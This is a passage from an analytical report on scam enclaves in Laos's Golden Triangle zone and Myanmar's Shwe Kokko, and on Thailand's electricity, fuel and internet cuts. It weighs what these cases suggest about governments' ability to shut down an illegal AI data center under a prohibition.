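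Laungaramsri reads that silence as a sign of dependence on Chinese business, while *Contested Borderlands* reads it as a practical decision to protect a development project. The silence is consistent with both explanations, so it is little help in choosing between them.

The sanctions did not stop the zone from growing. By March 2023 it had more than twenty hotels and dozens of high-rise office buildings, and Kings Romans claimed to have invested $2 billion, equivalent to more than a tenth of Laos's annual output. American sanctions like these freeze property within reach of American law and bar Americans from dealing with the people named. They do most damage to a business that needs dollars, American customers or American suppliers, and a casino that takes yuan needs none of these. In the same month, Crisis Group's staff saw several million-dollar transactions at the casino's cashier desk,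 in bundles of 100-yuan notes that people carried away in shopping bags and holdalls.

### Whether Lao police could enter

Crisis Group concluded from its interviews that the zone's authorities had sole jurisdiction in practice. The company's police called themselves a public security bureau, like the police in China, and Lao police reportedly needed the zone's permission to enter. This is hard to reconcile with reports from earlier fieldwork that Lao police raided the workers' settlement and Lao soldiers patrolled the zone. The zone may have become more closed after 2018, or Lao police may always have been able to raid shacks at the edge but needed permission to enter the towers in the middle.

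The Lao police had some presence in the zone even in 2023. Crisis Group found posters in hotels and elsewhere in which the police banned human trafficking and torture and told people to hand over illegal weapons and electric shock devices during December 2022. Nikkei Asia's Lao source had also said that someone at ministerial level could act. These accounts suggest that the barrier was political. A local officer could not investigate the company's tenants on his own initiative, but the government could send police in if it was willing to confront or persuade Zhao.

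There were similar doubts about the zone's port and airport. In 2020 a Kings Romans subsidiary reportedly paid Laos $50 million for a majority stake in a river port a few kilometers upstream. The company also planned an airport inside the zone, but Thai and Myanmar airspace was too close, so Zhao agreed to build it about 5 kilometers away as a joint venture with Laos. *New airport, Mekong port in Laos could divert revenue to China* (2023), from the U.S.-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, cites unnamed Lao officials and residents who said Lao authorities would have no right to inspect either site. Neither was finished at the time, so these were mostly predictions. The prediction about the airport may be too pessimistic, because international flights need permission from the Lao state, which is also a partner in the project.

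### The raids

The Lao government eventually had to act against the zone's scam centers. In 2023 Crisis Group saw a guarded compound of four high-rise buildings with barred windows and razor wire, where residents said people were locked up and made to defraud strangers online. Other scam workers in the zone worked voluntarily and were paid. By then the authorities had closed several operations, especially those using forced labor. China had pressured both the Lao government and the zone's management, and the Lao government had also pressured the management. Many of the operators moved to Myanmar, including to Shwe Kokko.

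In a larger crackdown in August 2024, Lao police working with Chinese police arrested 771 people in the zone. In September 2025, the acting head of the zone's Lao administration told foreign ambassadors that there had been 17 raids and 2,528 arrests since 2022, with suspects from 25 countries. If the two counts use the same method, about 30 percent of those arrests were made in August 2024. Laos handed Chinese and Vietnamese suspects over to their governments and sent others home through their embassies. The total comes from an official who was trying to improve the zone's image, but The Laotian Times' *Golden Triangle Magnate Awarded Medal for Contributions to Laos Security* (2024) separately reports the August figure.

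That article was mainly about Zhao's latest honor, a Third-Class Development Medal. The governor of Luang Namtha, Boten's province, presented it to him on 6 December 2024 for giving a provincial police force about $59,400 in money and materials. The president had granted the medal by decree on 29 October, two months after the August arrests. Zhao had already received a medal for bravery in 2022. The reports of the raids describe arrests of call center gangs, and neither The Star nor The Laotian Times mentions any charge against Zhao or his company. During the ambassadors' visit, a Kings Romans representative said that the company had supported the country's police and defense forces.

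The raids are evidence against the idea that Laos had lost control of the zone, because police arrested hundreds of people in a few weeks in a place they had supposedly needed permission to enter. But Laungaramsri's account better explains whom the police targeted, because China had been demanding action and police arrested call center gangs, not the company's leaders. Laos can evidently remove tenants from the zone when China helps. It is unknown whether Laos could remove Zhao, and the medal suggests that it did not want to.

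Under an AI prohibition, an illegal data center that rented a building from Kings Romans would be in roughly the same position as the scam operators. If Zhao owned or protected the data center, the government would have to confront the company itself, which it has so far avoided. Chinese support for the prohibition would probably make a large difference in either case.

### Decline in 2025

The zone's economy weakened after the crackdown. The Laotian Times' *Golden Triangle SEZ Tax Revenue Plunges 49% in 2025* reports that 551 businesses closed in 2025 and that revenue fell from 127.73 billion kip (almost $6 million) to 32.27 billion (about $1.5 million). These totals amount to a drop of about 75 percent, while the headline gives 49 percent. One of the totals may be wrong, or the headline percentage may refer to something else, such as a target.

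Officials blamed the closures and problems in collecting tax, not the raids directly. Many businesses did not keep proper accounts, and a lack of money and poor coordination had delayed surveys of firms in the zone. One planned remedy was to make sure that Kings Romans passed on all identity card fees to the state budget, so the company was apparently still handling money from what is normally a government service.

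Even the higher total for 2024 is small for a project of this size. But Laos gains more than tax from the zone. The state has its share in the project, its officials have income from the company, and the province has new roads. If tax were the main benefit, the government might have given up the zone more readily under pressure from China. According to Crisis Group, Bokeo was once among the poorest provinces in Laos and is now among the better-off, with the steepest fall in poverty of any Lao province since 2013. This improvement gives the government a reason other than corruption to keep the zone open, although residents nearby also complained about crime, drug use and growing inequality.

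### The prime minister's demands in August 2026

Prime Minister Sonexay Siphandone visited the Golden Triangle zone on 18 August 2026, the day after visiting Boten. State media put investment there since 2007 at around $10 billion, but the developers had carried out only 60 percent of the activities in their contracts. According to Vientiane Times' *PM calls for stronger regulation of Golden Triangle SEZ*, he asked for closer regulation of entry and exit, and for payments for trade, wages and services to go through Lao banks. He also asked officials to make the zone's state-run management committee more effective and to improve the concession agreement in line with the law.

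These requests suggest what the state still lacked. It would have little reason to insist on Lao banks if most of the zone's money already passed through them. Entry was still a concern nineteen years after the zone opened, although Lao immigration officers had been stamping passports there for much of that time. The request about the concession suggests that Zhao's contract still did not fit the law eight years after the 2018 decree.

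The state's presence had nevertheless grown. More than 400 government officials were working in the zone, alongside more than 10,000 registered workers and over 10,000 other people, including investors, residents and tourists. In 2011, according to the Lao government's strategy, the government body that oversaw special zones had only seven staff stationed in zones nationwide. The two staff figures are not directly comparable, because the 400 officials come from many departments, but the increase is too large for that difference to explain all of it.

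Many people had apparently left. Zone authorities had claimed 65,000 residents in September 2025, about three times the total a year later. Unregistered workers or exaggeration in the earlier figure may explain some of the difference.

Sonexay asked the developers to attract more tourists and investors, and wanted more airline links with neighboring countries. He did not propose closing the zone or replacing Kings Romans. The government was adding controls while trying to keep the project going, which is close to what Tan, Diana and Walker would expect. The case would support their view more strongly if the controls took effect.

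There is little sign yet of whether they have. No revised concession appears to have been published by early December 2026. On 8 November, Srisuk (2026) reported clear signs of economic revival in the zone in *Laos Cracksdown on Golden Triangle Scam Hubs*, an article for the Chiang Rai Times in northern Thailand. Even if the zone recovers, it could still be much smaller than it was before the losses of 2025.

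### Electricity and internet

The developer built the zone's electricity, water and telecommunications systems, according to the Lao government's strategy. The strategy does not name the outside suppliers. The zone could draw power from the Lao grid, from Thailand across the river, or from both. Invest Laos lists telecommunications and internet among the zone's planned activities, so a company inside may sell connections to other tenants. That company would still need a link to a larger network, and no public account identifies the provider.

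Whether Laos could shut down a large computing facility in the zone by cutting its power depends on who supplies the electricity. Laos could do this at Boten if the national electricity company supplied the data center. If the power came directly from Thailand, Laos might need Thai help, and Thailand could act without asking Laos. None of the reports on the raids mentions a cut in power or internet service, and in Bokeo the Lao government could send its own police.

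## Shwe Kokko: a private city on militia land in Myanmar

Shwe Kokko lies on the Moei River in Myanmar's Karen State, facing Thailand, about 16 kilometers north of the trading town of Myawaddy. In 2017 the company Yatai began building a city there, which it called a special economic zone. Myanmar's investment authorities had approved only 59 villas. The Karen Border Guard Force (BGF), a militia allied to Myanmar's army, provided the land and protection. It renamed itself the Karen National Army (KNA) in 2024.

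The Lao government granted the land for Boten and the Golden Triangle zone and could in principle take it back. The business at Shwe Kokko depended instead on a militia commander, Saw Chit Thu, and has survived a government inquiry, the arrest of Yatai's founder, and British, European and American sanctions.

### How the militia got the land

The Karen National Union (KNU), an armed movement of the Karen people, ran a trading post near the site from 1968 and taxed the goods that crossed the river. Myanmar's army captured the post in 1995 with the help of a KNU breakaway faction whose commanders included Chit Thu. *Gambling Away Our Lands* (2020), a report by the Karen Peace Support Network, a coalition of Karen civil society groups, describes how the army let Chit Thu's forces share in the border trade and logging. His forces set up a sawmill, and the village of Shwe Kokko grew up around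 it. In 2010 the faction became the Border Guard Force (BGF), with thirteen battalions under the army's formal command.

In early 2017 the BGF called the villagers to a meeting in their temple and told them it would take their farmland for a "new city expansion". Han reports in *Shwe Kokko*, written for the magazine Frontier Myanmar after a visit in July 2019, that the militia paid the equivalent of $1,600 an acre. Residents had asked for $4,800, but one said that people who lost land did not dare argue.

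### The Yatai venture

Yatai's chairman, She Zhijiang, grew up in China's Hunan Province and made his fortune in online gambling in the Philippines. He became a Cambodian citizen by royal decree in January 2017. Yatai registered a subsidiary in Myanmar the following month and reportedly signed a partnership agreement with Chit Thu at about the same time. The two men held a public signing in Yangon that September, in front of the city's mayor and a Chinese diplomat.

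They planned a $15 billion city with an airport, casinos, a 1,200-room hotel and its own police station. Yatai presented it as part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program. The Karen Peace Support Network found that Yatai's maps of the transport links were distorted or fictional, and that one supposed Chinese state-owned partner was a fake. In August 2020 the Chinese embassy said the project had nothing to do with the initiative.

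By then many outsiders believed the claim, partly because early reports had confused Yatai with Jilin Yatai, a company controlled by a Chinese local government. Frontier Myanmar's *MIC approves Border Guard Force-backed luxury villas project* made this mistake in 2018. Cheng (2022), in a profile of the project titled *Shwe Kokko Special Economic Zone / Yatai New City*, found that the error spread as far as a U.S. Senate spending bill, which said that China was trying to colonize Karen territory with 320,000 settlers. Congress later dropped the clause. Boten's managers had created a similar impression by borrowing Chinese slogans and uniforms.

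The militia held 20 percent of the venture's registered equity. Official figures from 2019 show that investors from Cambodia held about 68 percent and investors from Malaysia about 12 percent. Justice For Myanmar's *Who powered the expansion of cyber scams in Myawaddy?* (2025) also reports the 20 percent stake and says that the BGF held it through its company Chit Linn Myaing. A figure of 30 percent also circulates but, if accurate, it more likely describes a share of the profits than registered equity. Only the partnership agreement could confirm that, and the partners do not appear to have published it.

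The equity is a poor guide to what the militia earned, because the 2019 figures cover only the villa project, a small part of what Yatai built. The BGF also earned money outside the venture by leasing land to scam syndicates and selling them security, according to US-ASEAN Business Council's *OFAC Sanctions Karen National Army and Saw Chit Thu*. Some of the money went to the commander's relatives. Using 2022 records, Justice For Myanmar's *The Karen Border Guard Force/Karen National Army criminal business network exposed* found that Chit Thu and his three children together owned at least half of six companies in the militia's network.

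### What Myanmar approved

Chit Thu and the company's representatives took their plan to the Karen State government in December 2016. The state's chief minister told them the state government could not approve investments above $5 million and sent them to the Myanmar Investment Commission, a national body. They started building in 2017 without waiting for the commission's answer. In July 2018 the commission approved a first phase of 59 villas on 10.3 hectares, at a cost of $22.5 million.

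A Yatai booklet gives the area of the full plan as 180,000 *mu* (12,000 hectares). Han reports 180,000 acres, about six times as much. Someone probably mistook *mu*, a Chinese unit, for acres, because the two accounts of the first phase differ by the same factor. Even on the smaller figure, the commission had approved less than a thousandth of the planned area.

The "Provisional Rules" booklet for the Myanmar Yatai Shwe Kokko Special Economic Zone said that the Karen State government had officially approved the zone and authorized its management committee. Myanmar's 2014 SEZ law, however, requires the national government to form a central body, which then appoints a zone's management. When the Karen Peace Support Network compared the booklet with the law in 2020, Shwe Kokko was not among Myanmar's three recognized zones. Yatai promised investors ten years without income tax, while the law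 allowed eight. Neither Yatai nor the militia had any legal authority to waive a national tax.

The Karen State government says it ordered Yatai in early 2019 to stop building outside the approved area. That May its security minister, a serving army colonel, made what the chief minister called surprise checks. He reported about 100 Chinese workers, all with papers, and no unauthorized construction. Two months later, Han saw at least several hundred Chinese workers and construction across a wide area. Han's escort, a BGF major, admitted that the company had gone beyond its permit. He said this was no problem because approval for the next phase might come soon, but the commission had not received an application.

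Other estimates of the workforce were much higher. Residents thought there were about 10,000 Chinese workers in late 2018, and the BGF later gave a figure of 3,000 up to December 2019. Neither number is reliable, but both make the minister's report hard to believe. Chit Thu announced in August 2019 that work had stopped, but Yatai's own drone footage from October showed that it had continued.

### Who held which powers

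The BGF controlled access to Shwe Kokko. Its guards kept outsiders away from the construction site, and Myanmar officials could not enter the area without telling the militia in advance. Yatai had its own security force inside. The Karen Peace Support Network estimates that about 1,000 of the Chinese workers had trained as security personnel, some of them former soldiers from Yunnan. The Chinese guards at first objected to Han's team taking photographs, even though a BGF major was accompanying the team.

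Ordinary police had little influence even in Myawaddy. At a public meeting there in September 2019, a resident said officers had refused to act on complaints about Chinese businesses because the BGF far outnumbered every police unit in the town. Lao police entered the Golden Triangle zone once their government was willing to send them, but the police in Myawaddy would have needed the army's help.

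People inside had no functioning court. Cheng, citing an investigation by the Chinese magazine Caixin, reports that online gambling firms paid more than $900 a month but demanded compensation from anyone who left within six months. Workers had no legal recourse under Myanmar, Thai or Chinese law. A case from Yulong Bay Park, a nearby compound partly owned by Chit Thu's son, suggests what could happen to people who complained. According to a Chinese press report retold by Justice For Myanmar, a man there complained to the park's management committee after a failed escape and was then handcuffed and tortured. He got out only after Chinese police received a complaint and a "local military", probably the BGF, intervened.

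Myanmar had no immigration or customs control on this part of the border, according to Cheng, and many workers crossed the river from Thailand. Some later obtained papers. In June 2022 an immigration official in Myawaddy counted 1,225 Chinese nationals living legally at Shwe Kokko. Electricity and telephone service also came from Thailand, so the militia did not control the supply of either.

Yatai wanted its own payment system, whereas shops at Boten had taken yuan. BCB, a Singapore-based company, supplied a mobile payment app called Fincy and a blockchain (a digital ledger with copies on many computers) that was meant to record every transaction in the city. The system would let people pay each other without a bank. The Karen Peace Support Network thought it would appeal to Chinese gamblers because it would hide their identities. Fincy went online in 2020 without approval from Myanmar's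 government, and people used it to gamble and to send money into Shwe Kokko.

When this became public in August 2020, BCB announced that Fincy was leaving the project. Yatai could ignore Myanmar's financial rules as long as the BGF protected it, but it could not make a foreign supplier stay. The gambling business later grew without the app, so it must have found other ways to move money.

### The 2020 inquiry and the coup

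How much the army knew, and how far it controlled Chit Thu, mattered when the government tried to intervene. The Karen Peace Support Network argues that the project could not have gone ahead without the army leaders' approval. By regulation, each BGF battalion included thirty army officers, and the army had six camps around Shwe Kokko. The minister whose inspection found nothing wrong was also an army officer. These facts are strong evidence that the army knew about the construction, but weaker evidence for the network's further claim that the army had absolute control of the BGF. Cheng describes the BGF as Chit Thu's personal army in practice, which fits the events of the following winter better than the network's claim does.

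In June 2020 Myanmar's civilian National League for Democracy government announced a tribunal to investigate Shwe Kokko. The Chinese embassy supported the investigation. Yatai hired a public relations firm and began giving interviews. In Frontier Myanmar's *Shwe Kokko is ‘not part of BRI’ says developer Yatai*, the company's vice president, Harry Wang, said that construction had stopped, apologized for exceeding the permit and explained that Yatai had thought it was building on private land. Asked about online gambling by other firms on the site, Wang gave the same defense that Boten's developer had used: "What other companies do is their business, not Yatai's."

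The army then turned against its ally, the BGF. By October it was investigating at least three senior officers, reportedly for taking bribes from the BGF to ignore the project. In December there were reports of clashes between soldiers and the militia. In January 2021 the army pressed Chit Thu to resign, and his men threatened to leave with him. Han, Kean and Weng wrote that month in *Will the Kayin BGF go quietly?* of concern that the ultimatum could set off new fighting. If the army had had absolute control, it could have replaced him without that risk.

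On 1 February 2021 the army overthrew the civilian government. According to Justice For Myanmar, the BGF had reportedly made a deal with the army weeks earlier to lead military operations in the area and keep its businesses. The timing is uncertain, because Chit Thu said after the coup that his forces would not take sides, and it was only in May that a BGF member told Frontier Myanmar they had heard that the project could resume as a joint venture with the army and that the investigation would end. Chit Thu may have hidden an earlier agreement, or the two sides may have settled the terms over several months.

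The exchange is better documented than its date. The BGF helped the army suppress protests and fight the KNU, and by May it had permission to reopen its businesses on the border, as Frontier Myanmar's *With conflict escalating, Karen BGF gets back to business* reported. While the army supported the inquiry, it was a real threat to Yatai, but once the army needed Chit Thu's soldiers, it had a strong reason to leave his business partners alone.

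### Growth under military rule

Reporters who returned to Shwe Kokko in 2022 found multistory hotels where they had seen construction sites two years earlier. They also found online scams. An accountant working there said companies were recruiting people with false promises of well-paid jobs, and that those who wanted to leave had to pay.

Justice For Myanmar's analysis of satellite images shows more than a hundred new structures at the main site between December 2022 and December 2024, many of them tower blocks. The project also spread to a new site to the southwest. Light at night had increased steadily since 2019, and a Thai power cut in 2023 seemed to have little effect on it. Some of the new tenants probably came from northern Myanmar, where a crackdown that began in late 2023 pushed many scam operators south.

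Chit Thu gained more freedom from the army as it lost ground elsewhere. In January 2024 he renamed the BGF the Karen National Army (KNA), supposedly to distance it from the army. But when resistance forces took Myawaddy that April, the KNA helped the army retake it.

He also promised to deal with the scams. In May 2024 he announced that all foreigners doing "online business" in the Myawaddy area had to leave by October. Some operators moved farther south, but Justice For Myanmar found no large exodus. In early 2025 Yatai invited the BBC on a tour to show that the scams had gone. The company controlled where the journalists could go, but they still concluded that fraud was probably the city's main business.

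### Sanctions and an extradition

Britain sanctioned Chit Thu, She Zhijiang and Saw Min Min Oo, a BGF colonel on Yatai's board, in 2023. The European Union sanctioned Chit Thu, two of his officers and the Chit Linn Myaing group in 2024. In May 2025 the United States designated the whole militia a transnational criminal organization. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Burma Warlord and Militia Tied to Cyber Scam Operations* also lists Chit Thu and two of his sons.

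The United States imposed a second round of sanctions on 8 September 2025, according to the official notice in the Federal Register (2025). It covered three people and six companies. They included She Zhijiang, two Yatai companies and Chit Linn Myaing, according to the Treasury text in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US Treasury Department sanctions individuals and companies in Cambodia and Myanmar*.

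These sanctions covered the militia that protected the city as well as its developer, unlike the American measures against Zhao Wei's network in Laos. They still had little visible effect on construction. The hundred new structures went up during the two years in which Britain and the European Union imposed their sanctions. Much of the militia's income came from rent and security fees on its own territory, where no foreign government could freeze it. The effect of the American sanctions on Shwe Kokko is harder to judge because they came in the same year as new Thai power cuts.

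She Zhijiang was already in prison by the time of these sanctions. Thai police had arrested him in Bangkok in August 2022 on an Interpol notice, based on a 2014 Chinese warrant for running illegal online gambling. He fought extradition for more than three years. The Constitutional Court ruled against him in October 2025 and the appeals court gave final approval on 10 November, according to Caixin Global's *Fugitive Tycoon Behind 15 Billion Myanmar Gambling Hub Extradited to China* (2025). Thailand handed him over on 12 November, as Khaosod English's *Thailand Extradites a Suspect in Illegal Gambling Operations to China* (2025) reported.

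She Zhijiang was flown to Nanjing, where Chinese officers reportedly formally arrested him. The Standard's *Alleged KK Park financier extradited from Thailand to China* reports that the accusation against him involves 200 gambling platforms with 330,000 Chinese participants. He denies wrongdoing, according to The Star's *Thailand extradites gambling kingpin She Zhijiang to China* (2025). As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a trial or verdict.

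A Yatai official said that the developer's arrest would have no effect on Shwe Kokko. Chit Thu said at the time that the project had halted, but most of the recent building came later. The militia stayed loyal to the developer, and Chit Thu organized a prayer ceremony for him in August 2024. US-ASEAN Business Council's *OFAC Sanctions KNA Individuals and Companies* still described him as the majority shareholder in September 2025. An enclave can evidently stay open while its developer spends three years in a foreign prison, provided that someone else controls the land.

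### Demolition and relocation

The army had let the project resume, but under pressure from China and others it carried out raids and demolitions at Shwe Kokko and at KK Park, another large scam compound near Myawaddy. On 11 June 2026 it announced that it had demolished 56 of the 77 buildings on its list at Shwe Kokko. It planned to use heavy machinery on 57 of the 77 and explosives on the other 20. By 6 July it had demolished 69.

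Residents were unimpressed by the demolitions. One told Burma News International, in *Myanmar junta claims it demolished nearly 60 cyber scam buildings*, that the army had chosen riverside buildings that had long stood empty and had already been stripped of everything valuable. Scam operations continued in houses, hotels and guesthouses. Soldiers at the checkpoints searched ordinary people but let vehicles carrying scam workers and equipment pass without inspection.

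These accounts come from anonymous residents and news outlets that oppose the military government, so they may understate what the army did. But other evidence suggests the damage was limited. The 77 buildings are fewer than the number built between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. A Myawaddy resident quoted in Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns* said the business had shrunk slightly, but also described large-scale construction on the outskirts of Shwe Kokko and a shift toward the village of Thit Kathi.

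The militia's role is less clear. In June a local source said the KNA no longer guarded the scam sites directly but did not arrest anyone either. Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border* reports that by September the KNA itself was moving the operators in daily convoys to a new complex outside the village of Kyawkayhta. KNA members hired vehicles from local villages at high rates and sent armed escorts, so the drivers felt safe.

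The KNA bought the land for the complex in 2023 and started building in 2025. It therefore had another site well before the bulldozers reached Shwe Kokko, though it may not have bought the land as a fallback. The KNA built the complex even though the KNU, whose troops operate in the area, had formally banned scam facilities there.

### What the militia can move

The company at Boten held its powers under an agreement with Laos that covered one piece of land, so it could not have taken them elsewhere. Shwe Kokko's operators had no such powers, because Yatai invented the SEZ title. They paid for armed protection, which the KNA can provide wherever its soldiers are strong enough.

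Operators can also change protectors. The KNU's company leased out land in 2020 for a compound called Huanya. The KNU says it gave up the project in 2022 after learning of illegal activities there. Another company took over the lease, and several large new buildings were complete by early 2024. Other operators have gone to areas controlled by a separate Karen militia, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army.

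Defeating the militia that protects an enclave does more damage than raiding the enclave's tenants. In Kokang, on Myanmar's border with China, another army-allied militia sheltered a large scam industry until losing a war in late 2023. Tens of thousands of Chinese nationals were detained and sent home. Some operators stayed in the north in smaller groups, and many moved elsewhere, including to Myawaddy. China had pushed for the crackdown in Kokang but has less influence around Myawaddy, which is much farther from its border.

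A scam center can move at little expense because most of its working equipment is computers and phones, which fit in a hired car or truck. Generators can move too, though they need regular deliveries of fuel. Operators have to leave the towers, dormitories and power lines behind, but they can manage for a while by renting houses and hotel rooms.

An AI data center would be much harder to move. The servers that hold the chips are its most valuable parts, and they could be trucked out if the militia had enough warning of a raid. But before thousands of chips could run again, the owner would have to equip the new site with a large power connection with transformers, a cooling system and fast data lines. The KNA's complex at Kyawkayhta only had to house office workers, yet the KNA started building it in 2025 and was still moving people in during September 2026. Unless the owner had prepared a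 second site, an army could put the data center out of action for many months by demolishing the building, even after the chips had been removed.

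## Thailand's cuts of electricity, fuel and internet to the Myawaddy enclaves

Shwe Kokko and the other compounds around Myawaddy got much of their electricity, fuel and internet service from Thailand, just across the Moei River. Thailand cut the power lines to two of the largest in June 2023, but the compounds grew afterward. In February 2025 Thailand cut its remaining lines to Myawaddy and two other border towns, stopped fuel exports and blocked internet connections. The compounds' lights then dimmed and thousands of workers left, but builders were still putting up new compounds that October.

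### Power from two countries

Thailand's Provincial Electricity Authority (PEA), a state utility, sells electricity to villages across the border under a 1996 cabinet resolution. Phaicharoen and Boonreak, in *Thai authority cuts electricity to 2 regions in southeastern Myanmar*, report contracts for 21 grids in Myanmar totaling 43.75 megawatts. Shwe Kokko's share was 8 megawatts, which is small for an AI data center. The buyer, a BGF major's company called Shwe Myint Thaung Yinn, supplied the scam compounds.

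PEA earned little from these sales. The Nation's *PEA clarifies on supply of electricity to border areas of neighbouring countries* (2025) puts its revenue from Myanmar at about 800 million baht a year (roughly $24 million), less than 0.2 percent of its total. Thailand had far more to lose if the militia retaliated by closing the border, because cross-border trade is worth about 100 billion baht a year, according to Thai PBS World.

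The compounds probably drew on Myanmar's own grid too. Justice For Myanmar obtained electricity ministry data showing that supply to Karen State rose from about 20 megawatts in 2019 to 58 megawatts in 2022, while supply to the country as a whole fell by 10 percent. Over the same period, the main scam sites around Myawaddy became brighter at night while residential areas became darker. The increase in Karen State's supply was almost five times Shwe Kokko's Thai contract, but it went to the whole state, and the compounds' share is unknown. Supply to the state began to fall in 2023 as Myanmar's energy shortage worsened, so the national grid was a poor replacement for Thai power by the time Thailand made its first cut.

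### The cut of June 2023

Myanmar's military government asked for this cut. Shwe Kokko's contract expired on 28 February 2023. The buyer wanted a temporary extension, but Myanmar's embassy in Bangkok told the Thai side that the government would not renew the contract. PEA switched off the supply at 12:05 a.m. on 6 June and also cut power to the area around KK Park. According to an anonymous source, Chit Thu had warned Thai officials that he would close the main border crossing in retaliation, but goods were still moving normally later that day. Thai authorities cut cross-border internet connections soon afterward.

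The compounds had prepared for the cuts. The chief of the Thai district opposite said Shwe Kokko had five to ten generators, and by the afternoon one resident was running his company's computers on a generator. Frontier Myanmar's *Myanmar’s cyber-scam industry limps on amid regional crackdown* cites a Thai soldier on the river who said that for weeks the compounds looked inactive by day but lit up at night.

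Justice For Myanmar used satellite data to measure the longer-term effect of the cut. It compared daytime images from before and after the cut to find new buildings, and tracked each site's night-time light from the beginning of 2019 to mid-2024. Besides the growth at Shwe Kokko, it found more than 20 new structures at KK Park between February and December 2024. Light at KK Park had risen rapidly since mid-2022, while light in Hpa-an, the capital of Karen State, had fallen slightly. A general improvement in the state's electricity supply is therefore unlikely to explain the increase at KK Park.

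Night-time light indicates activity, but a satellite records the same brightness whether a lamp runs on Thai power or a diesel generator. The data also cannot show how fast the compounds would have grown if Thailand had left the lines connected. In *Reliability-qualified Nighttime Lights for Disaster Impact and Recovery in cloud-impacted tropical Regions*, a study of the Philippines, Principe, Reinke and Jones (2026) warn that persistent cloud limits this kind of monitoring in the humid tropics. The June cut came early in Myanmar's rainy season, so satellites could have missed a dip that lasted a few weeks. Clouds cannot explain a rise over several years, or the new buildings.

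Thai fuel probably ran some of the generators that replaced Thai power in the compounds. Justice For Myanmar saw evidence that a subsidiary of Thailand's state oil company had supplied fuel to Shwe Myint Thaung Yinn, the company that had bought Shwe Kokko's electricity.

The compounds may have gone on using Thai electricity as well. A list of connections published by the Thai news outlet Prachatai shows that Shwe Myint Thaung Yinn still operated another line, from Ban Huai Muang to Myawaddy. When Thailand cut that line in February 2025, many lights at Shwe Kokko went out, although the city's own contract had ended long before. The simpler explanation is that some of Myawaddy's electricity had been reaching the city, though its operators may only have turned lights off to save fuel.

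Pinkaew Laungaramsri, who had called for power cuts before 2025, blames the failure partly on Thailand. She told Brunwasser in *Final crackdown?* that the scam operators had backup power, but also that Thai institutions did not coordinate and lacked the will to keep the restrictions in place. Electricity brokers, legitimate businesses, the BGF and some Thai officials lost income from the cut and pushed back. The 2023 cut was a weak test of how much the compounds depended on Thai supplies, because Thailand cut off one source and left others open.

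### The cut of February 2025

Thailand acted more forcefully after traffickers took Wang Xing, a Chinese actor, to a scam compound in Myanmar. He had traveled to Thailand for a film job that did not exist. His rescue in January 2025 caused alarm in China, and Chinese visits to Thailand fell 15 percent the following week. A senior Chinese police official then went to the border to press for action.

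Thailand's National Security Council approved the cuts on 4 February. At nine the next morning, PEA cut the power at all five of its remaining connection points with Myanmar, according to Radio Free Asia's *Thailand cuts power to Myanmar’s scam centers in anti-crime push* (2025). Two supplied Myawaddy, two supplied Tachileik in Shan State, and one supplied Payathonzu, farther south. Together they had supplied 20.37 megawatts.

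The government also banned exports of goods that could help the compounds replace what they had lost, including generators, batteries, solar panels, cables and engine oil. Brunwasser counts eleven banned products, including fuel. The Phnom Penh Post lists eleven besides fuel, because it adds a vaguely worded category of products related to fraudsters.

Reports of the immediate effect vary. The Phuket News' *Myanmar towns powered down but not out* (2025) carried a photograph of Shwe Kokko on the first night of the cuts and estimated that about 40 percent of the usual lights were off, mainly in high-rise buildings. The Nation's *Will Thailand successfully end call-centre gangs after utility cuts?* (2025) reported that electricity consumption there fell 40 percent. Thailand's prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, later said consumption had fallen by the same percentage across all the affected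 areas. The consumption figure may have started as the estimate of lights, since PEA's meters could not record what private generators produced. A Radio Free Asia reporter in Shwe Kokko on the first night saw the city still lit and apparently doing business as usual.

Two weeks later, the drop in night-time light was larger. Global Times' *China's satellite images capture how nights in Myawaddy dimmer after power cuts* (2025) reports that a center at the Chinese Academy of Sciences compared satellite images from early February and 20 February. The center found a drop of about 52 percent at Yatai's city and around 90 percent at several other compounds, including KK Park.

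Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, presents these percentages as falls in electricity supply, but the satellite measured brightness. An operator short of fuel would probably switch off signs and street lamps before computers, so electricity use may have fallen less than the light did. The compounds were also losing people, and empty dormitories are dark even when they have power. By the end of February some 7,000 workers were waiting to go home. Two images taken weeks apart are not enough to separate these causes. Shwe Kokko had been without its own Thai contract since 2023, and its smaller fall in brightness may mean that it had more generators than the other compounds.

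Tachileik needed Laos to replace the electricity it lost from Thailand. The town already received some power from Laos, and its authorities arranged to buy more as soon as Thailand cut the power, expecting to replace it within days. But on 7 February Laos announced that it would reduce its supply to Tachileik from 30 megawatts to 13, according to Khaosod English's *Thailand Sets Six-Month Timeline for Myanmar Border Power Cut, Begins Review* (2025). Laos's reasons are unclear.

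### Generators and smuggled fuel

Border residents told Brunwasser that the fuel ban hurt more than the loss of electricity. Large parts of Myawaddy had lacked grid power since fighting damaged a substation in December 2023, but everyone needed fuel for vehicles, water pumps and generators.

For a few days, Myanmar's army made the ban much more effective. Residents said soldiers were holding more than 40 fuel trucks at a checkpoint on the road from central Myanmar, according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar junta blocks fuel to eastern border scam center town* (2025). In Shwe Kokko, fuel rose to almost 20,000 kyat (about $10) a liter before it sold out. On 14 February, fuel in Myawaddy cost 135 baht a liter and almost every filling station was empty, according to The Nation's *Myawaddy in crisis as oil prices soar to 135 baht per litre* (2025).

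By a rough calculation, fraud earns enough from each unit of electricity that the scam operators could afford to generate their own even at such prices, if they could get the fuel. A diesel generator burns about a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour. Replacing all 8 megawatts of Shwe Kokko's old contract day and night would take about 48,000 liters a day, or one or two tanker trucks. The fuel would cost about $18 million a year at 35 baht a liter, the price of diesel in Payathonzu before the ban, and about $70 million at 135 baht. Justice For Myanmar cites a United States Institute of Peace estimate that Shwe Kokko brought the army and the militia $192 million a year in profit.

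By March the price of fuel in Myawaddy had fallen to about 7,000 kyat a liter, still roughly double the price before the cuts. Radio Free Asia's *Thailand’s power and fuel cuts hurting ordinary Myanmar residents* (2025) quotes a resident saying that the scam gangs were getting fuel with the help of armed groups. People also drove into Thailand, filled their tanks and sold the fuel at home. A merchant said that smugglers still brought in the banned Thai goods and that buyers could get the same things from China.

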